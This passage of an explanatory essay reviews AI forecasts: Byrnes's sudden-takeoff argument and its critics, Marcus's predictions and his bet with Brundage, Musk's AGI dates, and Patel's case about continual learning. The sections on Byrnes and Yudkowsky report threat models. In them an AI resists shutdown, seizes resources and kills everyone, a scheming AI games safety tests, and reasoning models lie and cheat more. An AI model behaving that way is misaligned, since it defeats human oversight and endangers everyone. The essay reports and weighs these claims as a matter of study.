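Byrnes argues that a method like this could exist even though no one has found it, because simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. People took surprisingly long to put wheels on suitcases, and mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that a late discovery is possible, but not that one is likely in any particular decade.

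His estimates of what would follow are extreme:

- **Computing power.** Training a human-level AGI would take less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the AGI would need at most 2 × 10²², which would have cost about $13,000 at the 2025 price quoted above.
- **Research.** Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take somewhere between 0 and 30 person-years of work. By Byrnes's account, the authors of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs, assume millions.
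- **Calendar time.** The method would go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most. A single training run might even cover the whole distance.

Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short because of how the system would learn. An LLM gets much of its ability early on by imitating human writing, and then has trouble going beyond what people know. He compares a brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero started from nothing, but once it could play like a skilled human, the same process soon made it far better than any human. By the time a brain-like AI could do useful intellectual work, it would already have overcome the main obstacles, and its developers could then enlarge it, speed it up and copy it.

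There would be very little warning. Until shortly before superintelligence, the new method would look like a niche research topic, much less useful than the LLMs of the day. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to train it, so a government that monitored only the largest data centres would probably miss it.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes two reasons to expect a sudden jump. AI might improve itself, with each version designing a better one, or it might resemble a machine that does little until someone installs the last gear. Byrnes relies on the second reason and thinks self-improvement would only shorten a period that was already short. Ruthenis took a similar view in an earlier post, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, which treats general intelligence as a property that a system either has or lacks. In his view, a system's abilities increase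 sharply once it has this property, and safety measures that worked on weaker systems may fail.

Even if Byrnes is right, Ruthenis's one-year limit doesn't follow. Byrnes's upper estimate is two years, and that only covers the time until superintelligence arrives, before anyone has died. But he starts counting while the method still seems unimportant, which may be earlier than Ruthenis has in mind.

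### Why the AI might not care about people

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that current LLMs are mostly nice because they imitate people. He illustrates the role of imitation with invented figures for a hard mathematical proof. A network with random weights might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining on human text raises this to 0.1%, and all later training raises it to 30%. On these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 powers of ten of improvement. On this argument, most of the model's behaviour, including its decency, comes from human writing.

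A brain-like AI would learn from rewards instead. If it watched a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that people who queue get ice cream, and it might learn what the man wants. But this would not make it want him to be happy. People usually care about one another, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. An AI would have such drives only if its programmers built them into its reward function, the code that determines what counts as success. Nobody knows how to write code that does this. Programmers have trouble even with simple goals, as when a program playing *Tetris* paused the game forever to avoid losing.

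Without social drives, the AI would treat people as part of its surroundings and act kindly only while that was useful. Byrnes is working on the missing reward function and doesn't think the problem is hopeless, but he believes a solution needs a conceptual breakthrough.

This argument applies to only some of the breakthroughs Ruthenis has in mind. If the new approach is a slight change to LLMs, the system will still have learned mostly from human text, and Byrnes's main reason for expecting callousness will be weaker. Byrnes does think that reinforcement learning gradually erodes the benefit of imitation, and he cites heavy users who found that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier LLMs.

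Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a broader case that doesn't depend on a brain-like algorithm in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that developers don't choose an AI's goals directly. Training adjusts billions of weights until the system behaves well, and nobody can tell from the weights what goals it has acquired. The goals that led to good behaviour in training may lead to very different behaviour once the AI has more options. Evolution, for example, favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it produced people who use contraception.

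Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that almost any goal gives a superintelligence reasons to acquire energy and materials, and to stop people from switching it off or building a rival, so it could kill everyone without hating anyone. They add that engineers couldn't learn from the first serious failure and try again, because it would be fatal. Yudkowsky had made many of these points before in *AGI Ruin*, which he published as a loose list because people who expected to survive AGI each wanted him to answer a different objection first.

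### Eight years of progress in one

Several readers who shared Ruthenis's doubts about LLMs did not accept his conclusion. One called the sentence about everyone dying extremely overconfident, especially after so much scepticism. Another gave the rough picture a 60–70% chance of being right but said the conclusion didn't follow from it. Someone else doubted that a single breakthrough would be enough and thought AGI might well take decades.

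Kwa tried to calculate how unusual the breakthrough would have to be. He estimated that the switch to transformers had less than doubled the rate at which prediction error fell. Ruthenis's claim would require a much larger speed-up. If the breakthrough came in 2033, eight years after the essay, with little progress before it, the next year would have to produce roughly eight times as much progress as an ordinary year.

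Kwa thought that if a big innovation did come, a milder version was more likely. A somewhat different design might appear in 2027, overtake transformers in 2029 and make progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast from then on. At that pace, eight years of progress would take between 4 and 5.5 years.

Kwa also went through the three other technologies Ruthenis had mentioned and found a real jump in performance only in rockets. Cars in about 1910 were only slightly better than horses, and mechanical refrigerators replaced poor early models and ice shipped from Maine.

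Ruthenis found this pattern interesting and suggested a reason for it. A new kind of technology usually starts out bad, and people begin to buy it when it becomes slightly better than the old kind, so the changeover looks smooth. But he said his argument with Kwa had been about how designs change, and that a sudden leap in ability after AGI was a different topic. On that topic he preferred to model AI directly rather than compare it with other technologies, but he called the dispute a "bottomless rabbit hole" and declined to go into it.

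Ruthenis has some grounds for distrusting the comparison. Kwa measured progress by prediction error, which Ruthenis doesn't accept as a measure of intelligence. Byrnes likewise expects a new learning algorithm to have its own relationship between computing power and performance. A handful of past technologies also can't rule out an exception. But *A Bear Case* doesn't set out a direct model of the year after the breakthrough, so there is none to check. The earlier post describes a sharp threshold, but Kwa's view denies that there is one. A reader of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* also asked why, if people already have general intelligence, an AI that crossed the threshold wouldn't simply be like a person.

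Byrnes's more detailed version drew a more detailed reply. A critic in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that weaker versions of the new method would come first. Developers would combine them with LLMs and run them on large clusters, because an early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain to do the same work. In the critic's view, a much bigger machine would already be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, and people would notice. The critic added that a simple idea can take years to develop, as modern LLMs did, even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

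The critic also thought that the history of board games supported a slower takeoff. AI took many years to go from average to champion level at chess and Go. A system like AlphaZero needs perhaps 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play. The critic expected AI in general to gain less from extra computation around the level of top humans than AlphaZero did. A lab with spare data centres could cover a 300-fold increase quickly if its first working system ran on a single gaming card, but not if that system already filled the data centres. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on how efficient the first version is, which nobody can know yet.

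One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, a post arguing against sudden takeoff, expected AI to improve roughly 100-fold over 6 to 12 months, not 10,000-fold within days. After that, the commenter expected progress to have to wait for new hardware. This forecast might satisfy the first part of Ruthenis's claim, but the AI would take most of the year to reach its full strength.

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* warns more generally that people can tell a story about runaway self-improvement for almost any promising kind of AI, and that the story sounds convincing until they learn what the bottleneck is. They could have told it about the expert systems of past decades, which ran on hand-written rules. Anyone who thinks LLMs are another false start should ask why the same story would be true of whatever replaces them.

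### Sceptics about extinction

Some critics accept that AI may become extremely capable but doubt that it would kill everyone. Clara Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, focuses on their claim that humanity gets only one try at alignment. She calls the intelligence explosion probably the most controversial premise among people who worry about superintelligence. She argues that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right. They could study the failures of weaker systems before building stronger ones.

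Her objection works better against the one-year limit than against the danger itself. Weaker systems help only if they fail in ways that resemble the failures of stronger ones and developers respond to those failures. A gradual takeoff could still end badly, but it would take longer than Ruthenis says.

Others think AI's goals will turn out better than Byrnes or Yudkowsky expects. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that if the new AI worked like a brain, developers could make it kind for the same reason that some people are kind. Byrnes would agree that this is possible in principle, since he is trying to do it, but he doubts that anyone will know how in time. The reader also noted that many designs could follow LLMs, some much safer than others, and that it isn't obvious the first one to work would be the brain-like kind Byrnes fears.

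*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* put the chance of doom at around 5%. Believers in doom often reply that their critics haven't engaged with the details. The essay quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who observed that small groups with unusual beliefs tend to develop a private language. Outsiders don't bother to learn it, so they attack the conclusion in general terms and the insiders feel unanswered. But this essay was written by someone who works on alignment, had studied the specific arguments, and still rejected the conclusion. People who know the arguments well still disagree about the risk. Byrnes, who has also studied them, finds it baffling that anyone puts it as low as 50%.

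Another objection is that AI depends on people to operate the power stations and chip factories it needs. An AI that killed everyone too early would soon stop working, so one with long-term goals has a reason to wait. Byrnes thinks the wait would be short, because there would already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, which could rebuild industry with little preparation. A commenter replied that supply chains would make rebuilding slow and painful even for a superintelligence, unless it could invent nanotechnology that makes what it needs from local materials.

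### Multiplying the steps

Ruthenis's sentence combines three claims. Given the breakthrough, AI must take off quickly enough to leave time for the rest to happen within the year. Given such a takeoff, it must have goals that are hostile to people or indifferent to them. Given both, it must kill everyone before the year is over. The probability that all this happens is

P(takeoff) × P(bad goals, given takeoff) × P(extinction, given both).

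The inputs in this table are illustrative. Nobody has measured them.

| View of the three steps | Takeoff | Bad goals | Extinction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure about all of them | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| Doubtful only about speed | 10% | 90% | 90% | 8% |
| Unsure about speed, fairly confident of the rest | 50% | 90% | 90% | 41% |
| Almost certain of all of them | 97% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

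A person can think each step is more likely than not and still think the whole sequence probably won't happen. To be 90% sure of Ruthenis's conclusion, they would need to be about 97% sure of each step. His phrase "by default" suggests he is at least 90% sure of the conclusion, but the published arguments don't support 97% confidence in even the first step.

Multiplying the probabilities can also understate the risk. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A sudden takeoff would leave little time for testing, so the next two probabilities should probably be higher if one occurs. The product also leaves out other ways everyone could die. People might use an obedient AI to kill everyone, or an AI might take five years to do it, in which case Ruthenis would be right about the danger despite getting the timing wrong.

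All these figures assume that the breakthrough happens. If it had a 40% chance of happening by 2035, the 15% in the first row would imply a 6% chance that it happens by then and people die in this way.

Some evidence about each step could arrive beforehand. For takeoff, the most useful evidence would be how any rival to LLMs develops early on. If weak versions sell first and improve over several years, Kwa and the critics of Byrnes will look right. If an algorithm that has never seen human text starts to learn language or unfamiliar jobs quickly on cheap hardware, Byrnes's case will become much stronger. So far there are only small hints. A commenter cited a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel in which AI agents, trained together from scratch, began to exchange signals with recognisable meanings. The lack of anything more impressive is weak evidence against Byrnes, because he expects the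 method to look unimpressive until the last two years. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are also relevant to takeoff, though less so to his version of it.

Researchers can study goals by experimenting with the reinforcement learning agents they already have. They could write a reward function meant to make an agent care about others, then make the agent more capable, give it a chance to gain by cheating, and see whether it still cares. They can also check whether LLMs become more deceptive as reinforcement learning makes up more of their training, as Byrnes expects. Bad results would be more informative than good ones, since a scheming AI would try to pass the test. Byrnes adds that an AI that keeps learning might miss an opportunity during the test and discover it later.

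The evidence on extinction is the easiest to collect in advance. People can count capable robots, measure how much of chipmaking and electricity generation still needs human labour, and test defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. If machines still couldn't keep the power on without people at the time of the breakthrough, an AI trying to survive would have a strong reason to keep people alive for longer than a year.

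## Marcus's yearly predictions and wagers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued since at least 2001 that neural networks have basic weaknesses. Around New Year he publishes a list of predictions about AI, and a year later he grades them himself. He has also offered large bets to AI optimists. These predictions and bets are easier to check than Ruthenis's forecast, much of which can't be tested until the 2030s.

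### Why Marcus expects scaling to fall short

Marcus thinks LLMs imitate patterns in human writing without keeping track of what is true. In an October 2025 lecture quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said they benefit from the Eliza effect, people's habit of crediting a program with human abilities.

Marcus thinks LLMs lack explicit symbols, which work like the x in algebra. Someone who knows the rule "double x" can apply it to a number they have never seen, whereas a network that has only learned from examples may get the usual numbers right and fail on unusual ones. He also thinks LLMs lack a world model, meaning a record of people, objects and events that the system can consult and update. A chess program stores the position of every piece, so it can't move a bishop that its opponent has captured. An LLM that only continues the text of a game might move the bishop anyway.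 The same weakness would explain hallucinations, which are made-up false statements such as a citation to a court case that never happened.

Marcus expects AI's problems to show up in rare situations. In his 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he argued that current methods easily handle everyday situations because there is so much data on them, which makes the whole problem look nearly solved. There is little data on unusual situations. People get through them by reasoning from incomplete information, but a system that depends on examples may fail badly. A few weeks before the letter, a Tesla summoned remotely by its owner drove into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport.

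More data and computing power would help with common cases without removing this weakness. Marcus points out that scaling laws are only observed regularities, which can stop holding. In 2012 he called deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, a better ladder, but said that a better ladder "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". He wants to keep deep learning and combine it with symbolic methods, an approach he calls neurosymbolic AI.

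Marcus predicted in 2022 that pure scaling would run out, and he sees the slowdown in pretraining gains in late 2024 as confirmation. But models kept improving through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and it is unclear whether that counts against him. An LLM that writes a program and runs it, or has Lean check its proof, already combines a neural network with symbolic software. Marcus could call this neurosymbolic AI while a believer in LLMs could call it an LLM with tools, which makes his theory harder to test than his forecasts.

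### The bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

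A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet. The judges will consider whether a task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if nobody has done it. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten unrelated systems would not count.

Let p be the probability that Brundage wins. His expected gain is 2,000p − 20,000(1 − p), which is zero when p = 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Below that, he should expect to lose money. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, and the winner chooses the charity for both. If Brundage cares only about choosing the charity, the calculation stays the same, because he risks control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000.

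At these odds, he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. If the ten tasks were independent and equally hard, AI would need about an 89% chance at each to give him that chance of getting at least eight. The tasks aren't independent, since a truly general AI might manage nearly all of them at once, but the figure gives a sense of how confident he had to be. Marcus breaks even with a 9% chance of winning, so his acceptance reveals little about what he expects. The two men warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

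In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus collectively gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. If they were right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000.

### How many of the ten tasks AI can do

Most of the tasks come from a list Marcus published in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* in April 2024. The bet leaves out physical jobs, such as cleaning an unfamiliar house, so the result won't depend on robots.

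| Task | Human standard | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult | Unsettled |
| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Possibly done |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult, according to the bet | Unsettled |
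| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Unsettled |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Unsettled |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Expert | Sometimes possible, not reliably |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement | The very best | Not shown |
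| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition | The very best | Not shown |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition | The very best | Not shown |
| 10. Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can verify | The very best | Partly shown |

Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win. If AI does the first six and also converts the proofs, that makes seven, so he still needs a great book, screenplay or discovery. He could therefore lose even if AI matched people at nearly all intellectual work. One reader who commented on the bet expected AI to be much smarter than the average person by 2027 but thought those last three tasks came close to superintelligence, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

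On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He didn't go through the tasks one by one.

AI is most likely to pass the novel task. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review by an outside grader, found that AI could perhaps already pass it at the end of 2025. The film task is harder because the system has to combine speech with pictures and recognise a joke from its timing. Neither Marcus nor the grader reports a test of the film task.

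For obituaries and legal briefs, the main obstacle is hallucination. Marcus put not making things up first on his list of things that people can do and AI in 2026 still can't, though he gave no error rate. Both tasks may be easier than they sound. A developer could have the system look up every cited case in a legal database before it finishes the brief, and the bet allows ten weeks for such work. The judges would still have to decide whether the result was persuasive.

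Marcus's video game task is hard to grade because it covers almost any new game. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a forecaster's predictions for the year, including an 80% chance that by December AI would play *Pokémon*, or a game about as difficult, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training for it. Even if that comes true, success at one game wouldn't show that AI can play almost any new game, and Marcus also wants the system to learn within hours.

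Whether AI can complete Marcus's software task depends on the word "reliably". METR's test suite contained 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time but only four reliably. Agents had also written, though not perfectly, a web browser and a C compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some easily checked software tasks that take a person years. For a 90% success rate, it expected the limit to be tasks that take hours or days. Most people would need longer than that to write 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The task also allows a non-expert to describe what the program should do, and it is harder to check automatically whether software satisfies such a person.

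AI seems furthest from the books and screenplays. In *AI #190*, an early October 2026 issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi still listed writing as something that needed work. This is some evidence, because he follows the field closely and often criticises people for underrating AI, but he wasn't judging books by the standard of the Pulitzer Prize.

AI may be closer to making the Nobel-level discovery that the bet calls for. AI agents have solved a Millennium Prize problem, which is arguably an achievement of that standing, but OpenAI's mathematicians directed them, and the bet allows little or no human involvement. In October, Zvi reported in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, and he thought the share should have been above 95%. Employees of an AI company are hardly neutral, but even they treated such a discovery as still to come.

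Marcus and Brundage made the proof task easier after a mathematician, Daniel Litt, raised concerns about it. The judges would pick 20 papers from different areas of mathematics whose proofs rely only on results already in formal libraries, or on a limited amount of extra reading. The AI would have to formalise all 20. OpenAI's Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof shows that AI developers can now formalise very difficult mathematics, but not that a system can formalise all 20 papers when somebody else picks them.

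Marcus's "approximately zero" is defensible if he was counting tasks that AI has completed under the bet's conditions. But the judges will ask which tasks are feasible, and two or three already look close to feasible. Marcus can still win the bet if he is too pessimistic about several more.

### Five predictions for 2029

The bet grew out of an earlier wager that nobody took up. In 2022 Elon Musk said AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't, and named five things AI would be unable to do in 2029: understand a film, understand a novel, cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and convert arbitrary proofs into a checkable form. Musk would win if AI could do at least three. Others soon joined Marcus's side, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced a pool of $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you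 $500,000 that you're wrong*, but Musk didn't reply.

Marcus is more likely to be wrong about these predictions than to lose his bet with Brundage. Four of the five tasks also appear in that bet, and none of those four requires a masterpiece. AI needs to do only three of the five to pass, so it could fail at cooking and one other task. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the five before 2030, with 99% for the novel task and 90% for the proofs. They expected Marcus to win the bet with Brundage in 2027 and at least three of his older predictions to fail within the following two years.

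In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three, because three separate systems would not be general. He calls this a clarification. This requirement makes the test harder to pass, but it fits his stated purpose in 2022 of testing the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

Marcus still rejects the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of AGI by 2029. Kurzweil has pointed out that writing like the best human poets is a higher bar than AGI and might take longer. Marcus published this point in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* and praised him for standing by his date. The same distinction applies to the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks, which Marcus added later.

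### Habryka's inversion test

Marcus says all seven of his main predictions for 2024 were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3. He asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, to criticise them. Habryka compared each prediction with its opposite to see which fitted the year better. A reader can usually find some sense in which a loose prediction came true, but comparing it with its opposite makes that harder.

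Marcus had predicted 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4. Using estimates of training computation from the research group Epoch AI, Habryka counted over 20 such models, from more than ten companies. The opposite prediction, fewer than 7 or more than 10, fitted better, but he gave Marcus 0.35 of a point because the original prediction had some truth in it.

Marcus also predicted "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" for 2024. Habryka gave this prediction no points because he thought reasoning models, which appeared that year, were clearly a massive advance. Overall, he scored Marcus at 3.25 out of 7, though he thought someone could argue for 4 or perhaps even 5.

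Marcus called this uncharitable. When he predicted 7 to 10 models, there were only about two, and people were surprised that he expected so many. He was most annoyed about GPT-5, because he had taken a risk by predicting that it would not come, had named it as his yardstick, and was right. A commenter found an old prediction market that gives him some support. In January 2024, it put the chance of GPT-5 appearing within the year at 76%. Marcus also objected that Habryka had counted the chipmaker Nvidia's profits, although the prediction concerned companies that build models, and had treated corporate experiments as lasting adoption.

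Habryka is right about the number of models, since Marcus gave an upper limit and the true figure was about twice as high. "At least 7" would have been correct. The GPT-5 prediction allows both readings because it begins with a claim about AI in general, then seems to define it by one company's product. Half a point would be fair, since the product didn't appear but a large advance by another route did.

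The test works poorly on vague predictions because their opposites are also vague. Marcus predicted "modest lasting corporate adoption", and Habryka took the opposite to be either almost no adoption or some of the fastest in American history, which leaves out adoption that is large but not record-breaking. Inversion works only when a prediction and its opposite cover every possibility, as they do for a prediction about the number of models. The test also doesn't separate easy predictions from hard ones.

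### Sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus sorted his predictions for 2025 by confidence. At the end of the year, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones (94%) as correct.

Many of the 17 predictions easily pass Habryka's test. Copyright lawsuits over AI continued, and hallucinations didn't go away. But few people had predicted the opposite, so these successes are weak evidence that Marcus understands AI better than the bulls do. In several others, he predicted that something would not happen that year, such as AGI arriving in 2025. He also predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, a limit so high that AI could have caused major job losses without reaching it.

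A few of his predictions were more informative. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. This prediction had a number and a date, and *2025 in AI predictions* marked it correct. He also expected agents to be unreliable except perhaps in very narrow uses. The same review marked down one optimist's prediction that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Marcus was plainly right compared with claims like that. But he didn't say how often an agent could fail and still count as reliable, and as 2025 ended, agents were getting good at software work whose results could be checked.

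Marcus's count also leaves out the riskier items on his list. He had suggested with medium confidence that the valuations of major AI companies might start to fall in 2025, and with low confidence that there might be a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part. Forecasts like these would have been a better test of his judgement, but he worded both as possibilities, and a forecast that something "may well" happen can't be proved wrong.

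Marcus also did not say what probability he meant by "high confidence". If he meant 95% for each prediction, his Brier score is about 0.055, far better than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% to everything. But an AI optimist who was equally confident in the less surprising predictions would have scored about the same on those.

Reviewing 2024, Marcus wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round. He also conceded that AI-generated misinformation had so far done less harm than he had feared.

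### The predictions for 2026

Marcus again predicted no AGI, for both 2026 and 2027. By his own criteria, the prediction was holding as of October 2026. He also doubted that many people would publicly disagree, but he was wrong about that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI and expected it within a couple of years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had already arrived, though he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

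Marcus expected humanoid robots for the home, such as Tesla's Optimus, to be "all demo and very little product". This looks right so far. In September the roboticist Rodney Brooks told him that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. Brooks had made the same prediction, so he isn't an independent judge.

Marcus predicted that work on world models and neurosymbolic AI would escalate. This is too vague to grade because he gave no measure, such as the number of papers or the amount of investment, and a single new laboratory might be enough to make it true.

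Marcus's financial prediction looks wrong so far. He wrote that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble and the moment when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. In October 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #192* that Anthropic had filed to go public and arranged $63 billion of new debt for computer chips. Lenders who had lost confidence would not have agreed to lend this much. Marcus allowed for valuations to rise before they fell and set no date for the fall, so he can't be conclusively wrong yet.

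Marcus's forecast of a growing backlash against AI fits the intense public dislike of the technology that Zvi reported in the same issue. Marcus also expected AI to become an issue in the American midterm elections for the first time, and he thought Donald Trump might eventually distance himself from it. He didn't define an election issue, and the forecast about Trump can't be proved wrong because Marcus said only that it "may eventually" happen.

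Marcus's last prediction was that his predictions would be less accurate than in 2025. He expected this because researchers had become more open to new ideas, a welcome change that made the field harder to predict. He made so few predictions this time that one clear miss would probably be enough to prove him right. His most likely miss is his prediction about investors, whom he also misjudged in 2024.

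### Musk's moving date

Musk's forecasts are bolder than Marcus's and easier to prove wrong. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". His reasoning, which Marcus reproduces in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, was that computing hardware for AI was growing at least tenfold every nine months or so and that software breakthroughs were arriving as well. The argument doesn't include an estimate of how much computing power such a system would need, so even perfect hardware figures could not have produced the date.

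Marcus offered to bet $1 million against Musk, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. They would have won if the best people still beat AI at even one intellectual task. Musk didn't respond.

The opposite of Musk's forecast described AI at the end of 2025 much better than the forecast did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. *2025 in AI predictions* calls it mostly false and adds that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. But Musk compared AI with *any* human, so the comparison has to include the things people do best.

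If "probably" meant 60%, Musk's Brier score for this forecast is 0.36. In 2025 he said that an AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year or, failing that, would arrive in 2026 "for sure". "For sure" means 100%, so he gets the worst possible score of 1 unless such a system appears by the end of 2026.

Musk seems to have given up on that date already. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus considers this the old prediction with a later date, and accuses Musk of making such claims to raise his companies' share prices. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* notes that the new version leaves out physical work, which gives it a clearer boundary, but it is as sweeping as before about digital work.

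Musk has predicted three times that the event was between one and two years away, and the first of those dates has passed. That is a reason to discount his dates, but it doesn't show that AI is decades from doing what he describes.

Musk's latest forecast has the same deadline as the bet between Marcus and Brundage. All ten tasks in the bet are digital, so if Musk is right this time, AI will be able to do all of them, and Brundage needs only eight to win.

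## The forecast that learning on the job is a decade away

Marcus bets on whether AI can do particular tasks. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks a model could do a long list of such tasks and still be unable to replace an employee, because it doesn't get better with practice.

In June 2025, Patel (2025) wrote that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools for his podcast. They tidied transcripts, picked clips to post and helped him draft essays, and he rated them 5 out of 10. A new human editor might do no better at first, but would be far more useful after six months of noticing what the audience likes and what Patel keeps rejecting. The LLMs lacked continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience during use, so they started every job with the abilities they had on the first day.

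Patel therefore estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had argued on the podcast that even if progress stopped, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each task. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel explained his doubts with a story about a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher there said that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel objected that each lab prepares its slides differently, that the biologist would soon have some other small task, and that nobody would build a separate training program for each one.

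Patel also noted that AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use Excel or a web browser. He thought this would be pointless if models were about to pick up such skills at work. But he accepts that, for common tools, it makes sense to train a skill once and give it to every copy of a model. The spending is better evidence of what models can learn by themselves now than of what they will be able to learn in 2030.

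Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, made a similar case in October 2025. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Patel, he said people should think of an agent as an employee or intern they might hire. Nobody hires one yet, he said, because agents don't remember what people tell them, can't use a computer well and aren't intelligent enough. He expected solving these problems to take about ten years. He based that estimate on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field succeed or fail, and offered no calculation.

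### An assistant's first month

Suppose a small architecture firm hires an assistant to handle its correspondence. In the first week, the owner rewrites most of her drafts. She learns that one client pays only if the invoice goes to his sister, that the owner's "fine, I suppose" means no, and that builders who write "no rush" have usually missed a deadline. By the fourth week, the owner leaves most of her drafts unchanged, and she couldn't list everything she now does differently.

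If the firm used an LLM instead, it could keep the whole month's emails and corrections in the model's context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the emails and corrections came to 50,000 tokens a day, 20 working days would add up to a million. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that several models had windows of one to two million tokens. A window that size could hold the first month of text but not the first year.

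Models do learn within a session. When Patel wrote essays with an LLM, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them, and its suggestions then improved. When the session ended, it lost everything it had learned about his taste.

In the Karpathy interview, Patel compared how much a model stores per token of its training data with how much it stores per token of what it is currently reading. Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves roughly 0.07 bits of storage for each token. For each token in its context window, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the window to working memory. But storing this much detail takes a lot of memory, and at Llama 3's rate the assistant's month would take up 320 gigabytes.

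Written notes take far fewer resources. The model could summarise each day's work and read the summary the next morning. It is easy to note where to send an invoice, but harder to describe how the owner likes to sound when she is annoyed with a client. Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

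The firm could also store every email in a database and let the model search it, a method called retrieval. A search for the client's name would find the instruction about his sister. But when a new builder writes "no rush", nothing in the message would lead the model to look up what happened with other builders.

Updating the model's weights every night would be the closest equivalent to how a person learns. Karpathy thinks that the brain does something like this during sleep, turning the day's events into lasting knowledge, and that LLMs have no such stage. Developers can already change a model's weights, but training a model on one month of office work is difficult for two reasons.

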